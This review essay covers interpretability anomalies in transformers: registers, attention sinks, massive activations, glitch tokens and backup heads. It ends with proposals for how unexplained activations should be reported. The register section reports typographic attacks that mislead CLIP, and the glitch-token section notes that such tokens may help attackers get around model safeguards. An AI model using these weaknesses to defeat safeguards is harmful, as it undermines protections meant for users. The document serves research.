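In language models, massive activations work like constants, and Sun, Chen and colleagues suspected that registers do too. They took versions of DINOv2 with registers and replaced the registers' hidden states after every layer with averages over 10,000 images, which removed any information specific to the input image. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 87.0 per cent, and the accuracy of the three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 points. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore regard registers as learned biases.

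This result is consistent with the table above, because a classifier can read information from a token even if the model doesn't use it. But the test measured only classification, so it would not detect information that the model needs for other tasks.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the origin of the bright patches. In a small OpenCLIP model, the long hidden states appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on those patches. They selected ten such neurons from the early layers, copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice, and set its activation to zero on all other patches. The bright patch moved to the chosen place. Copying equally high values into random neurons did not have this effect.

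They could also move the activations out of the image and into a blank token added to the input, which provides a register without retraining. On DINOv2, this raised LOST's score from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent of a version trained with registers.

The most direct evidence on what registers are for comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix. Jiang and colleagues set the ten neurons to zero, so that no token had a long hidden state, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. They then gave every attention head one extra key and one extra value, fixed at the averages they had measured for the blank token over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent. Because these constants are the same for every image, they can't store information about any particular one, so the model needs only a bias for this task.

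The blank token still picks up information about the image. In DINOv2, a classifier given only this token reached 84.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3 per cent for a patch from the centre of the image. Four trained registers also do slightly more than one token with large values can. When Jiang and colleagues merged the four into one by keeping the largest value in each dimension, the merged token's contribution to attention had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the original.

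Another of their tests confirms that a bright patch loses its own content. A misleading word written on an object can make CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, misclassify the object. Such attacks succeeded on 50.5 per cent of the test images. When the researchers moved bright patches onto the word, the rate dropped to 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they painted over the word.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that sinks in image models serve two functions. In the largest DINOv2, many sinks have value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual and act as no-ops. Others, mostly in deeper layers, have value vectors of normal length, and their heads add nearly the same vector to every token, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. When they replaced a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image, the final hidden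 states changed much less than when they used an ordinary patch's value. Most of the broadcast is therefore a nonzero constant, although the term suggests the shared memory that Darcet and colleagues had proposed.

In a model with registers, both functions moved to the registers. Gates on the heads' outputs nearly eliminated sinks in Qiu and colleagues' language models. In an image model that Fesser and colleagues trained, gates removed the no-op sinks but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A gate gives a head another way to do nothing, which replaces the no-op sink, but it doesn't supply the constant that a broadcast sink adds.

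### How general are bright patches?

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2. It also found bright patches in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so a model doesn't have to be large to have them. The results differed more in vision transformers that reduce image resolution from stage to stage. In one of these, PVT-b2, a classifier could correctly identify the position of every bright patch, the opposite of the result for DINOv2.

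Baxevanakis and colleagues add that bright spots in attention maps do not always coincide with long hidden states. The second-largest DINOv2 had such spots without matching long hidden states. This may depend on which layer is measured. Baxevanakis and colleagues used the output of the last layer, but Jiang and colleagues had found that bright patches in this model shrink there, and so had identified them one layer earlier. The replication does not explain why training produces such long hidden states.

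Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, used sparse autoencoders to study bright patches and concluded that they carry texture rather than information about the whole image. This result is hard to interpret because they used the smallest public DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no bright patches. They selected the 2.37 per cent of patches with the largest norms, which may have been ordinary patches with slightly larger norms than the rest.

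Designers have adopted registers before they were fully explained. *ViT-5* (2026) includes them as a standard part of a new vision transformer, with their own position signal. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes them as moving the sink to a controlled place rather than removing it. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes many images together, registers collect information from each image and exchange it across images, and later tasks use the result. Registers can serve as a memory if designed to, although under ordinary training they seem to act mainly as a constant.

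### Glitch tokens

On 5 February 2023, after two months of work, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that certain "glitch tokens" made GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail in ways nobody had documented. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single entry in the models' vocabulary. GPT-3 could not repeat it when asked, and it answered some requests to repeat glitch tokens with insults. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give varying answers at settings that should always produce the same answer.

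A few people already knew about this token. A Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), had challenged readers on 2 February to make GPT-3 repeat it. According to the thread, ChatGPT and one version of GPT-3 reliably answered "distribute", another version answered "disperse", and a model for writing code often produced both words. The author used such errors to work out which models were related.

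Follow-up work on glitch tokens appeared within days. A 9 February post listed in LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* used the tokens to identify the origins of several OpenAI models. On 14 February, Rumbelow and Watkins published a third part, on where the tokens came from. The same day, they added a note to their first post that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, though a version of GPT-3 still behaved strangely.

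This happens because these tokens are in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text. Developers build the vocabulary before training by finding strings that occur often in a collection of text, and they may then train the model on a different collection. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum for counting upwards together. The name was common enough in the first collection to get its own vocabulary entry, but it rarely appeared in the training text. Training shapes a token's embedding mainly when the token occurs, so the model had a vector for the name but had learned almost nothing about how to use it.

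Glitch tokens had no exact definition at first. One early test prompted GPT-3 and GPT-J, a similar open model, many times with each token in the vocabulary and counted how often they repeated it correctly. The test did not separate glitch tokens from fragments such as "acebook" and "ertain", which are hard to produce alone because they normally occur only inside longer words.

In May 2024, Land and Bartolo published an automatic method for finding glitch tokens that starts from the model's weights. If the explanation is right, glitch tokens should be recognisable by embeddings that training has barely shaped, before anyone sees the model misbehave. Land and Bartolo used this to pick out suspicious tokens, then prompted the models to repeat them. They found glitch tokens in many different models, which strongly supports the explanation even without a retraining experiment. The method is also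 useful in practice, because glitch tokens can disrupt software built on a model and may help attackers get around its safeguards.

A token's rarity doesn't explain why it produces one strange answer rather than another. A later series of forum posts searched a recreation of GPT-2's training text for the reasons and found a source for almost every token on the original list.

### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) came across backup heads while studying how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to". The model gave the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

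To confirm the role of the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated them by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. Other heads, which normally don't copy the name to the output, then began to do so. Wang and colleagues called these backup name movers and found them the most surprising of several redundant heads in the circuit. Researchers can overlook such heads in the intact model, and because the backups take over when a name mover is ablated, ablation makes the name mover seem less important than it is.

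McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ran into the same problem when they tried to automate ablation. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token. The total effect is the change in that score when the layer is removed and the outputs of later layers change as a result.

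For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disturb the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

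The effect doesn't require dropout, because the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the explanation, since switching off parts of a network at random during training makes backups useful. McGrath and colleagues guessed instead that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would also make backups useful, but they did not test this.

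### How much of the repair is only rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's score and the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

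They had expected nearly all of this to come from later heads and feed-forward blocks, but the final normalisation step contributes as well. Its divisor, S, is proportional to the length of the residual stream. A head that supports the correct token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter and reduces the divisor to S′. All other contributions to the score then grow. For a head with nothing after it except normalisation, the change in the score is

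Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δdirect

Suppose the score is 15, the head adds 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. More than half of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no other component has changed what it does.

The amount of rescaling depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens to which one head in the last layer of a small Pythia model contributed most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. Zero ablation can therefore make a head look redundant, or even harmful, purely because of normalisation.

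Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. Part of the rest comes from a few neurons that normally counteract earlier components and do so less after an ablation. These neurons differ between prompts. The amount of repair also varies greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeds the ablated head's original contribution, so the model predicts the token better without the head.

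Rushing and Nanda did not know why models repair themselves, but they tentatively suggested that each layer moves the current prediction a little closer to the right answer. If an earlier layer contributes less, later layers have more to correct and so contribute more. Self-repair would then be a side effect of this gradual correction, and training would not need to create backups. That would fit its presence in a model trained without dropout, but their evidence for the idea is preliminary.

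## What delayed the explanations?

Researchers usually had an explanation for an anomaly well before anyone tested one. The table compares seven cases by the date of the first causal test, meaning an experiment that changed the suspected cause, or compared models with and without it, to see whether the anomaly changed too.

| Anomaly | First report and its place in the paper | First explanation | First causal test | Time from report to test |
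|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | Nguyen and colleagues, 2016; an exception in a paper on visualisation | 2016: the neuron helps to recognise many classes | 2022, Elhage and colleagues: toy networks with different feature sparsity | 6 years |
| Attention sinks | Vig, 2019; an observation in a paper on a visualisation tool | 2019: nothing relevant to attend to | 2023, Xiao and colleagues: first tokens deleted, sink token added in training | 4 years |
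| Outlier dimensions | Luo and colleagues, 2020; main finding | 2020: position vectors | 2020, same paper: retraining without position vectors | None |
| Massive activations | Bondarenko and colleagues, 2021; main text, with details in an appendix | 2021: they help heads to do nothing | 2023, same group: retraining with gates or clipped softmax | 2 years |
| Bright image patches | Darcet and colleagues, 2023; main finding | 2023: storage for information about the whole image | 2023, same paper: retraining with registers | None |
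| Glitch tokens | Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023; main finding | 2023: almost absent from the training text | No retraining test; Land and Bartolo used the explanation to find new ones in 2024 | – |
| Backup heads | Wang and colleagues, 2022; main text | 2022: dropout | 2023, McGrath and colleagues: a model trained without dropout | 1 year |

Some entries depend on hindsight. For example, Bondarenko and colleagues found extreme values on SEP tokens, which count as massive activations only because of a definition from 2024.

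In all seven cases, someone offered an explanation in the same year as the first report. Several of these explanations were wrong or incomplete, so the last column can understate the delay. Luo and colleagues tested theirs immediately, but their model without position vectors performed too poorly for the result to mean much. Kaul and colleagues' comparison of optimisers, which supports the current explanation, came almost four years later. For attention sinks, Gu and colleagues' sigmoid experiment, which changed only the suspected cause, came five years after Vig's report.

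### How the first papers recorded their anomalies

Vig and Belinkov discussed attention to the first token in one paragraph of their experimental set-up. They called this attention "not informative", reported how common it was, guessed that tokens attend to the first token by default, and excluded it from their analysis.

Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token, but it still affected their results. They measured, for example, how much of a head's remaining attention came from nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. A token's remaining attention is one minus its weight on the first token, so if a noun gives the first token 90 per cent and a verb gives it 40 per cent, the verb counts six times as much as the noun. Vig and Belinkov found hardly any difference between parts of speech in the early layers, where heads give the first token little weight, but in later layers some heads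 seemed to specialise in attention from certain parts of speech. By this arithmetic, they had measured which words make a head rely on the first token least. That is close to what the no-op explanation is about, but they did not present it that way.

Another clue appears in a figure caption about Vig and Belinkov's tool, which can show how each dimension of a query and a key contributes to an attention score. To illustrate the tool, they pointed out a single dimension in one head of layer 8 that helps direct attention to the first token.

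*What Does BERT Look At?* gave its anomaly much more space. Clark and colleagues described attention to SEP in the introduction and in a section of its own, with the no-op hypothesis and the gradient test. They also found a similar pattern in a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, and took this as a sign that the pattern was not an accident of one training run. They did ignore SEP and CLS when they later scored heads on grammatical relations, but they noted in a footnote that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

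Kovaleva and colleagues could not explain why outlier dimensions emerge, but they had noticed that the same dimensions stood out in several parts of the model. An appendix lists the unusual dimensions in seven components of BERT-base, and dimension 308 is in all seven lists. Setting the corresponding weights to zero in the input embeddings and the linear layers had no significant effect, so they stopped investigating those weights and concentrated on LayerNorm. This was reasonable for a paper about which weights a model depends on, but weights that are unimportant to the finished model can still be a clue to how training produced the outliers. Elhage and colleagues later found that large outliers seem to need many layers that share the same coordinates, which fits the recurrence of the same dimensions across components.

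Bondarenko and colleagues stated the link between outliers and attention to SEP in their abstract and main text, but left the details to Appendix A, "Why do these outliers exist?". There they pictured one head in layer 11 processing one text and hypothesized that outliers help heads perform a no-op. They suspected that the large feed-forward layers and long training without limits on activations were partly responsible. Two years later, the same group made the no-op hypothesis the subject of *Quantizable Transformers*.

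A prominent place in the paper did not lead to a quick explanation. The hypothesis in the appendix was tested after two years, while the one in Clark and colleagues' main text was tested after about four. Filtering is also a weak explanation for the delay with attention sinks, since Clark and colleagues published a fuller analysis in the same month as Vig and Belinkov. But filtering may have affected who received credit, because the 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* cites Clark and colleagues but not Vig and Belinkov.

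### Separate literatures

Three groups of researchers came across these large numbers, one while studying the geometry of word representations, one while studying attention, and one while trying to quantise models. They used different names, including "outlier neurons", "null attention" and "structured outliers", so a search for one term would easily miss the other papers.

The research groups had little contact, as their citations show. Kovaleva and colleagues discuss Luo and colleagues' paper only in their acknowledgements, as an independent study of a similar effect. They do not cite Clark and colleagues' study of BERT's attention. Bondarenko and colleagues do cite that study, and used Vig's tool to draw their picture of the head in layer 11. But they cite neither Luo nor Kovaleva, who had both reported outliers in BERT within the previous year.

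Some researchers linked these anomalies early. Luo and colleagues traced BERT's outlier to the vector for the first position, which CLS always occupies. They added in one sentence, citing Kobayashi and colleagues, that CLS also receives much of the attention even though its vector is very short. They mentioned the outlier, the token and the attention pattern in the same paragraph, but went on to test position vectors. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues noted that quantisation researchers had made a similar observation to theirs. Their review of related work otherwise covers only methods for long texts.

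The best evidence that the separation caused delay is that progress came from a paper that drew on both literatures. Bondarenko and colleagues combined the no-op idea from research on attention with the extreme values from research on quantisation, which gave them a hypothesis they could test by changing softmax. Neither literature had produced that test alone. Findings on image models overlapped in a similar way. The survey reproduces a figure from *Quantizable Transformers* in which attention concentrates on background patches with small value vectors. Darcet and colleagues described bright background patches in the same year, after starting from a method for finding objects.

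The literatures were partly separate because they studied different things. Luo and colleagues had found outlier dimensions, while Bondarenko and colleagues had found mostly massive activations. If everyone had used one name for both from the start, researchers might have found each other's work sooner, but they might also have looked for one cause where there were at least two.

### Missing tools

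Kovaleva and colleagues wanted to know when outliers appear during training, but they knew of no public copies of BERT saved partway through, so they trained a smaller version, BERT-medium, on two graphics cards and saved it every 2,000 steps. The outlier weights began to diverge from the others after about 50,000 steps, around the time the model's prediction error began to fall. They left open whether one caused the other. They also could not be sure that they had reproduced the original process, because their model ended up with one outlier dimension, while the published BERT-medium has two.

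Researchers who later studied Pythia did not have this problem, because its developers had released many intermediate versions. Macocco and colleagues could date the appearance of last-layer outliers to within a few thousand steps without training any models themselves.

A lack of computing power is a less convincing explanation. In 2020, Luo and colleagues trained two versions of RoBERTa-base from scratch, each taking about 35 hours on four graphics processors. The later experiment that linked outliers to Adam needed less than 15 minutes on one. Anyone able to retrain RoBERTa could have compared optimisers on a small model, but they had no reason to suspect the optimiser until Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Before then, a large value in a fixed dimension was odd mainly because of its size, but this argument made its location puzzling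 too.

Polysemantic neurons are a similar case. The toy network that showed superposition was small enough to train easily in 2016, but researchers first needed the idea of replacing a real network with an artificial one whose true features they knew. Dictionary learning on a commercial language model did require large resources, but it came later and tested whether the explanation applied to that model too.

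### Practical need

Attention sinks became a popular subject only after they had become useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* covers more than 180 studies. The table in its appendix lists only five papers from before 2023, three from 2023 and 34 from 2024. It labels 19 of those 34 "Efficient Inference", which means running a trained model with less time or memory.

The survey also divides the research into three phases. Papers that use sinks begin in 2023, papers that explain them in 2024, and papers that remove them in 2025. The order is rough, since *Quantizable Transformers* had both explained and removed sinks by 2023, but it fits the way the work began, with practical needs. Xiao and colleagues wanted to save memory in long conversations, and work on extreme activations grew out of the need to quantise models.

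The uses Kovaleva and colleagues suggested for outlier dimensions were less pressing, because neither addressed a problem engineers already had. They thought an attacker might damage a model by changing a few weights, and that designers might train models faster by choosing starting weights that encourage outliers.

The survey's counts probably exaggerate the change. Research on language models grew quickly in these years, so papers on almost any part of them became more common. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, and a survey organised around that term will tend to miss work that used other words. It omits Vig and Belinkov, for example. The table often uses the year of formal publication, so it places Xiao and colleagues' paper in 2024.

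Engineers can often work around a problem without knowing its cause, so practical need does not always lead to an explanation. In 2021, Bondarenko and colleagues proposed three remedies for outlier activations: storing them with 16 bits, giving separate scales to different groups of dimensions, or training the model further with simulated rounding errors. None required knowing why the outliers existed. StreamingLLM likewise works by keeping four tokens, regardless of why models depend on them.

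Researchers sometimes explain anomalies without a practical need to do so. They explained polysemantic neurons mainly because they wanted to understand networks, and McGrath and colleagues tested the dropout explanation for backup heads within about a year. Backup heads directly affected ablation, a method that interpretability researchers used every day. An obstacle to research may therefore attract attention much as an obstacle to a product does.

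### Only explained anomalies are in the comparison

These seven anomalies are well known because researchers eventually learned something from them. The table leaves out anomalies that led nowhere, so it can't be used to estimate how often an anomaly leads to a finding or how much time researchers would waste by pursuing every one.

The selection also makes it hard to judge the causes of delay. Finding out whether filtering matters would require comparing filtered anomalies with unfiltered ones, including those that nobody ever explained. Vig and Belinkov reported what they removed. Filtering is most harmful when researchers don't report it, and those cases are also the hardest to detect because the papers contain no trace of the anomaly.

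No case shows that a better report would have led to an earlier explanation. Vig's 2019 report already included a repeatable measurement, a suspected reason and a proposed change to the model (the null position). Xiao and colleagues trained a model with a similar token four years later, when they needed one for long conversations. Their model had 160 million parameters, not much more than the GPT-2 that Vig had studied, so the experiment was already feasible in 2019.

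## What should a report of an unexplained activation contain?

Some anomalies are artefacts of the method used to find them. Unless a report lets readers check for this, they may try to explain something that isn't in the network.

### A meaning that changes with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single dimensions in BERT-base, which they call neurons. They took the final hidden state of the CLS token for each sentence and read the ten sentences with the highest values in a given dimension. For dimension 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions included several about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia included some that began with a date and described an event, and those from novels included some about people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher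 who used only one of these collections would have found a simple explanation and seen no sign that it was wrong.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ranked sets for single dimensions, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of the random sets. Across four datasets, a single dimension showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

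Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different cluster in each dataset. And some annotators saw patterns more readily than others, reporting from about 0.6 to 1.6 per direction.

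A dimension like this looks polysemantic, but so does a random direction, as Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 experiments had already suggested. Some meanings were consistent across datasets. For about 2 per cent of the pairs of a dimension and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the dimension in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets.

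### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with a language model. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged the hidden states for each review. Several directions in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could use the averages to predict this better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing. This is probably because random weights scramble the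 input without erasing it, so a classifier can pick up traces of words such as "awful".

Their remedy is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

estimates how often a random network would do as well. They used 20 copies, so the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a finding passes only if the trained network beats all 20.

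Classifiers trained on BERT's hidden states predicted sentiment better than guessing at every layer, but no layer passed this test. Classifiers for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The original comparison with guessing was therefore too easy. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers and 20 copies make for a coarse test. Méloux and colleagues also call their own test a very low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well.

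Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. In many settings, features from both kinds of model got similar scores on an automated test of interpretability. They did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, while in randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

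The randomisation method also mattered. Copies with random weights of the same typical size as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than a copy with the model's original starting weights did. A report that uses a random network as a control therefore has to state how the network was randomised.

### Hypotheses that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame many misleading results on hypotheses that no experiment could contradict. As an example, they improve on the claim that neurons which respond to particular features are "the foundation" of how a network functions, which can't be tested because "foundation" has no definite meaning here. A better hypothesis predicts that such neurons exist, but finding some means little without knowing how many to expect by chance. An even better one predicts that removing them reduces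 the network's accuracy.

The strongest report predicts how much accuracy should fall when particular neurons are removed, and on which inputs. For example, removing neurons that respond to curves should hurt the recognition of round objects, and removing the most selective ones should hurt it most. The report also includes a rival hypothesis, so that the experiment is informative whichever way it turns out. Here, the rival is that the network might rely on directions that combine several neurons, in which case removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

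Leavitt and Morcos also warn that a picture can feel like an explanation. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classifier's decision, were popular for years. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising the classifier's weights hardly changed many of these maps, and that some looked much like the output of an edge detector.

The criticism still applies. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. No family meets all three criteria. Analysis of attention weights, which first revealed attention sinks, meets none of them.

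### No agreed standard

Interpretability has no established standard for reporting an anomaly. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) notes that the field lacks a widely accepted way to audit even finished studies. It cites two papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared because of their methods. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called for established reporting practices.

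A precedent from biology is MIAME, a 2001 list of the minimum information others need to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. The items proposed below are inferred from the criticisms above and the history of the anomalies. Nobody has tested whether including them in reports leads to earlier explanations.

### Where, how large and how often

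A report should give the exact model, checkpoint (the particular saved copy), layer, dimension and token. Kovaleva and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found different outlier dimensions in BERT-base, although both had downloaded it from the same public library. Kovaleva and colleagues specify the version that ignores capital letters. Luo and colleagues say only "BERT-base", which could also mean the version that distinguishes capitals. If they used that version, it would explain the disagreement. Kovaleva and colleagues also mention in a footnote that they number dimensions from zero. Without this note, a reader looking for dimension 308 might inspect the one next to it.

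The layer matters too, and may explain why two groups disagreed about bright patches in one version of DINOv2.

When a report identifies the token where the activation occurs, it should also say whether the input began with a special opening token. In an example from *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has massive activations on the first full stop and none on the first word. When the researchers added the opening token, the massive activations moved to it. Two people could therefore run the same sentence through the same model and report different locations because their software has different default settings.

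The report should give a baseline for any size or percentage. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the median along with the largest values, so readers could see how extreme those values were. The 57 per cent of attention that went to the first token in GPT-2 is striking only because Vig and Belinkov's sentences were much longer than three tokens. In a three-token text, a head that spreads its attention equally already gives the first token 61 per cent on average.

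A report should say how often the anomaly occurs, because this can show what kind of anomaly it is. Frequency distinguishes massive activations from outlier dimensions, for example. The report should also say how much the activation's value varies between texts. Over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of only 141. This low variation suggested that the value works like a constant, even before Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing it.

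### Comparisons and controls

Checking other seeds and models helps separate general properties from accidents of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. An odd neuron in one model may therefore have no equivalent in another, although attention sinks appear in many model families. Results from other models can also narrow a claim. When Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment on a wider range of models, they found several that hardly depended on their massive activations.

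A randomised control shows whether training produced the anomaly. For attention sinks, the early stages of training can serve as the control, because a network starts with random weights. In Gu and colleagues' models, sinks appeared only after 1,000 steps, so they are not a by-product of the architecture alone. If the report claims that a neuron or direction has a particular meaning, the control should also include random directions, because in BERT these looked as meaningful as single dimensions.

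The report should describe at least one intervention and a matched control, which makes a similar change to something ordinary. Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed as many ordinary values as unusual ones, and so did Kovaleva and colleagues, who averaged over 1,000 random draws. These controls showed that zeroing values did not by itself cause the damage. Luo and colleagues had no matched control because their model without position vectors barely worked.

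Finding a well-matched baseline can take several attempts, as work on the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders shows. Heimersheim and Mendel used more realistic directions than Wes Gurnee's random ones, but each step away from the original hidden state also partly subtracted that state. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this subtraction has a large effect on the output. Without it, the baseline closely matched the reconstruction errors in layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 but matched them less closely in other layers, a difference they did not explain. Each group could correct the previous one because the previous group had described its baseline exactly.

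### Omissions, failed explanations and a deciding test

Researchers should state what they filtered out and how much of it there was. Vig and Belinkov did so for attention to the first token. In a footnote, they add that when they measured how widely a head spreads its attention, they also left out every token that gave the first token more than 90 per cent of its attention. The sink was strongest in those cases, so anyone who wants to study it knows which tokens to examine and that the published averages don't include them.

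The report should also include explanations that were tested and failed. Kovaleva and colleagues set selected weights in BERT's input embeddings to zero, including those for position, and found that the outliers in later layers did not come from there. This counts against Luo and colleagues' idea that position vectors cause outliers, at least in a trained model. But Kovaleva and colleagues reported the result in two sentences of a passage about a heat map, where someone interested in position vectors is unlikely to look.

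A report should include code so that readers can investigate questions its authors didn't think of. *House of Cards* found the exception in Mistral-7B using the code that Sun, Chen and colleagues had released. Running code can also reveal mistakes. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI system that evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents, using both the code and the write-ups. The system found 51 problems that human reviewers had overlooked.

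Finally, the report should name an observation that would show whether its proposed explanation is correct. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2016 that their turtle-and-diver neuron might detect "something underwater". They could have added that, if so, the neuron should respond to an empty reef but not to a turtle on a beach. Bondarenko and colleagues' no-op hypothesis led to such a prediction, which they then tested in retraining experiments.

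Few people who notice something odd will have done all of this, and requiring every item could discourage them from reporting it. Recording location, size, frequency and filtering takes little extra work, while testing other seeds and retraining can take a lot of compute. It seems better to publish an incomplete report that marks its gaps. Lan and colleagues raise a related concern that checklists for finished studies can give a false sense of rigour if people treat them as proof of quality.

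### The 2019 note on GPT-2, rewritten

The table puts what Vig and Belinkov knew about GPT-2's attention to the first token into the form proposed here. It also includes what Xiao and colleagues learned in 2023 by replacing the first tokens of a text. Vig and Belinkov could have included the 14 per cent baseline and the deciding observation in 2019, but neither appears in the original note.

| Item | Known in 2019 | Added by the 2023 replacement test |
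|---|---|---|
| Location | Smallest GPT-2; first token of each sentence; weak in the first layers | Llama-2-13B; first four tokens of a book |
| Size and baseline | 57% of attention on average, over 97% in some heads; an equal split would give about 14% | Perplexity 5,158 without the first four tokens, 5.40 with them |
| How often | Average over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, with a figure for every head | One book of 65,000 tokens |
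| Other seeds and models | None | A second family of models |
| Randomised control | None | None |
| Intervention and matched control | None | Four line breaks in place of the first four tokens: perplexity 5.60; all three versions kept 1,024 tokens |
| Filtered out | All attention to the first token; for one measure, also tokens that gave it over 90% | – |
| Explanations | Suspected: heads use the first token by default when nothing is relevant | Largely rejected: the model needs the meaning of the first tokens |
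| Code | Public visualisation tool | Public |
| Deciding observation | Replace the first token with an unrelated one and see whether the attention stays | The model still attended strongly to the line breaks |

The 2019 note described location, size and filtering well. Its main omission was an intervention. Vig and Belinkov could have run a simple one, without training anything, by changing the first word of each sentence and measuring the attention again.

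Xiao and colleagues started with two possible explanations for why the first tokens matter, their meaning or their position, and chose a test for which the two predict different results. The control was also well matched, since keeping the first four tokens and four fewer recent ones left the model with the same amount of text.

In Llama-2-7B, a line break would be a poor stand-in for an ordinary word because it can have massive activations of its own. The test used Llama-2-13B, which has them only on the first token, so this objection has little force here, though that was not yet known when the 2023 paper was written.

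The test also did not cover GPT-2 itself. In 2026, Ran-Milo and colleagues erased the first token's embedding in GPT-2, and the sink remained.

Neither replacement test shows whether heads use the first token because they have nothing relevant to attend to. Vig's proposed null position could have tested this if Vig had predicted that attention would move there from the first token. If the attention didn't move, that would be evidence against the default explanation.

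## Which publishing practices get puzzles followed up?

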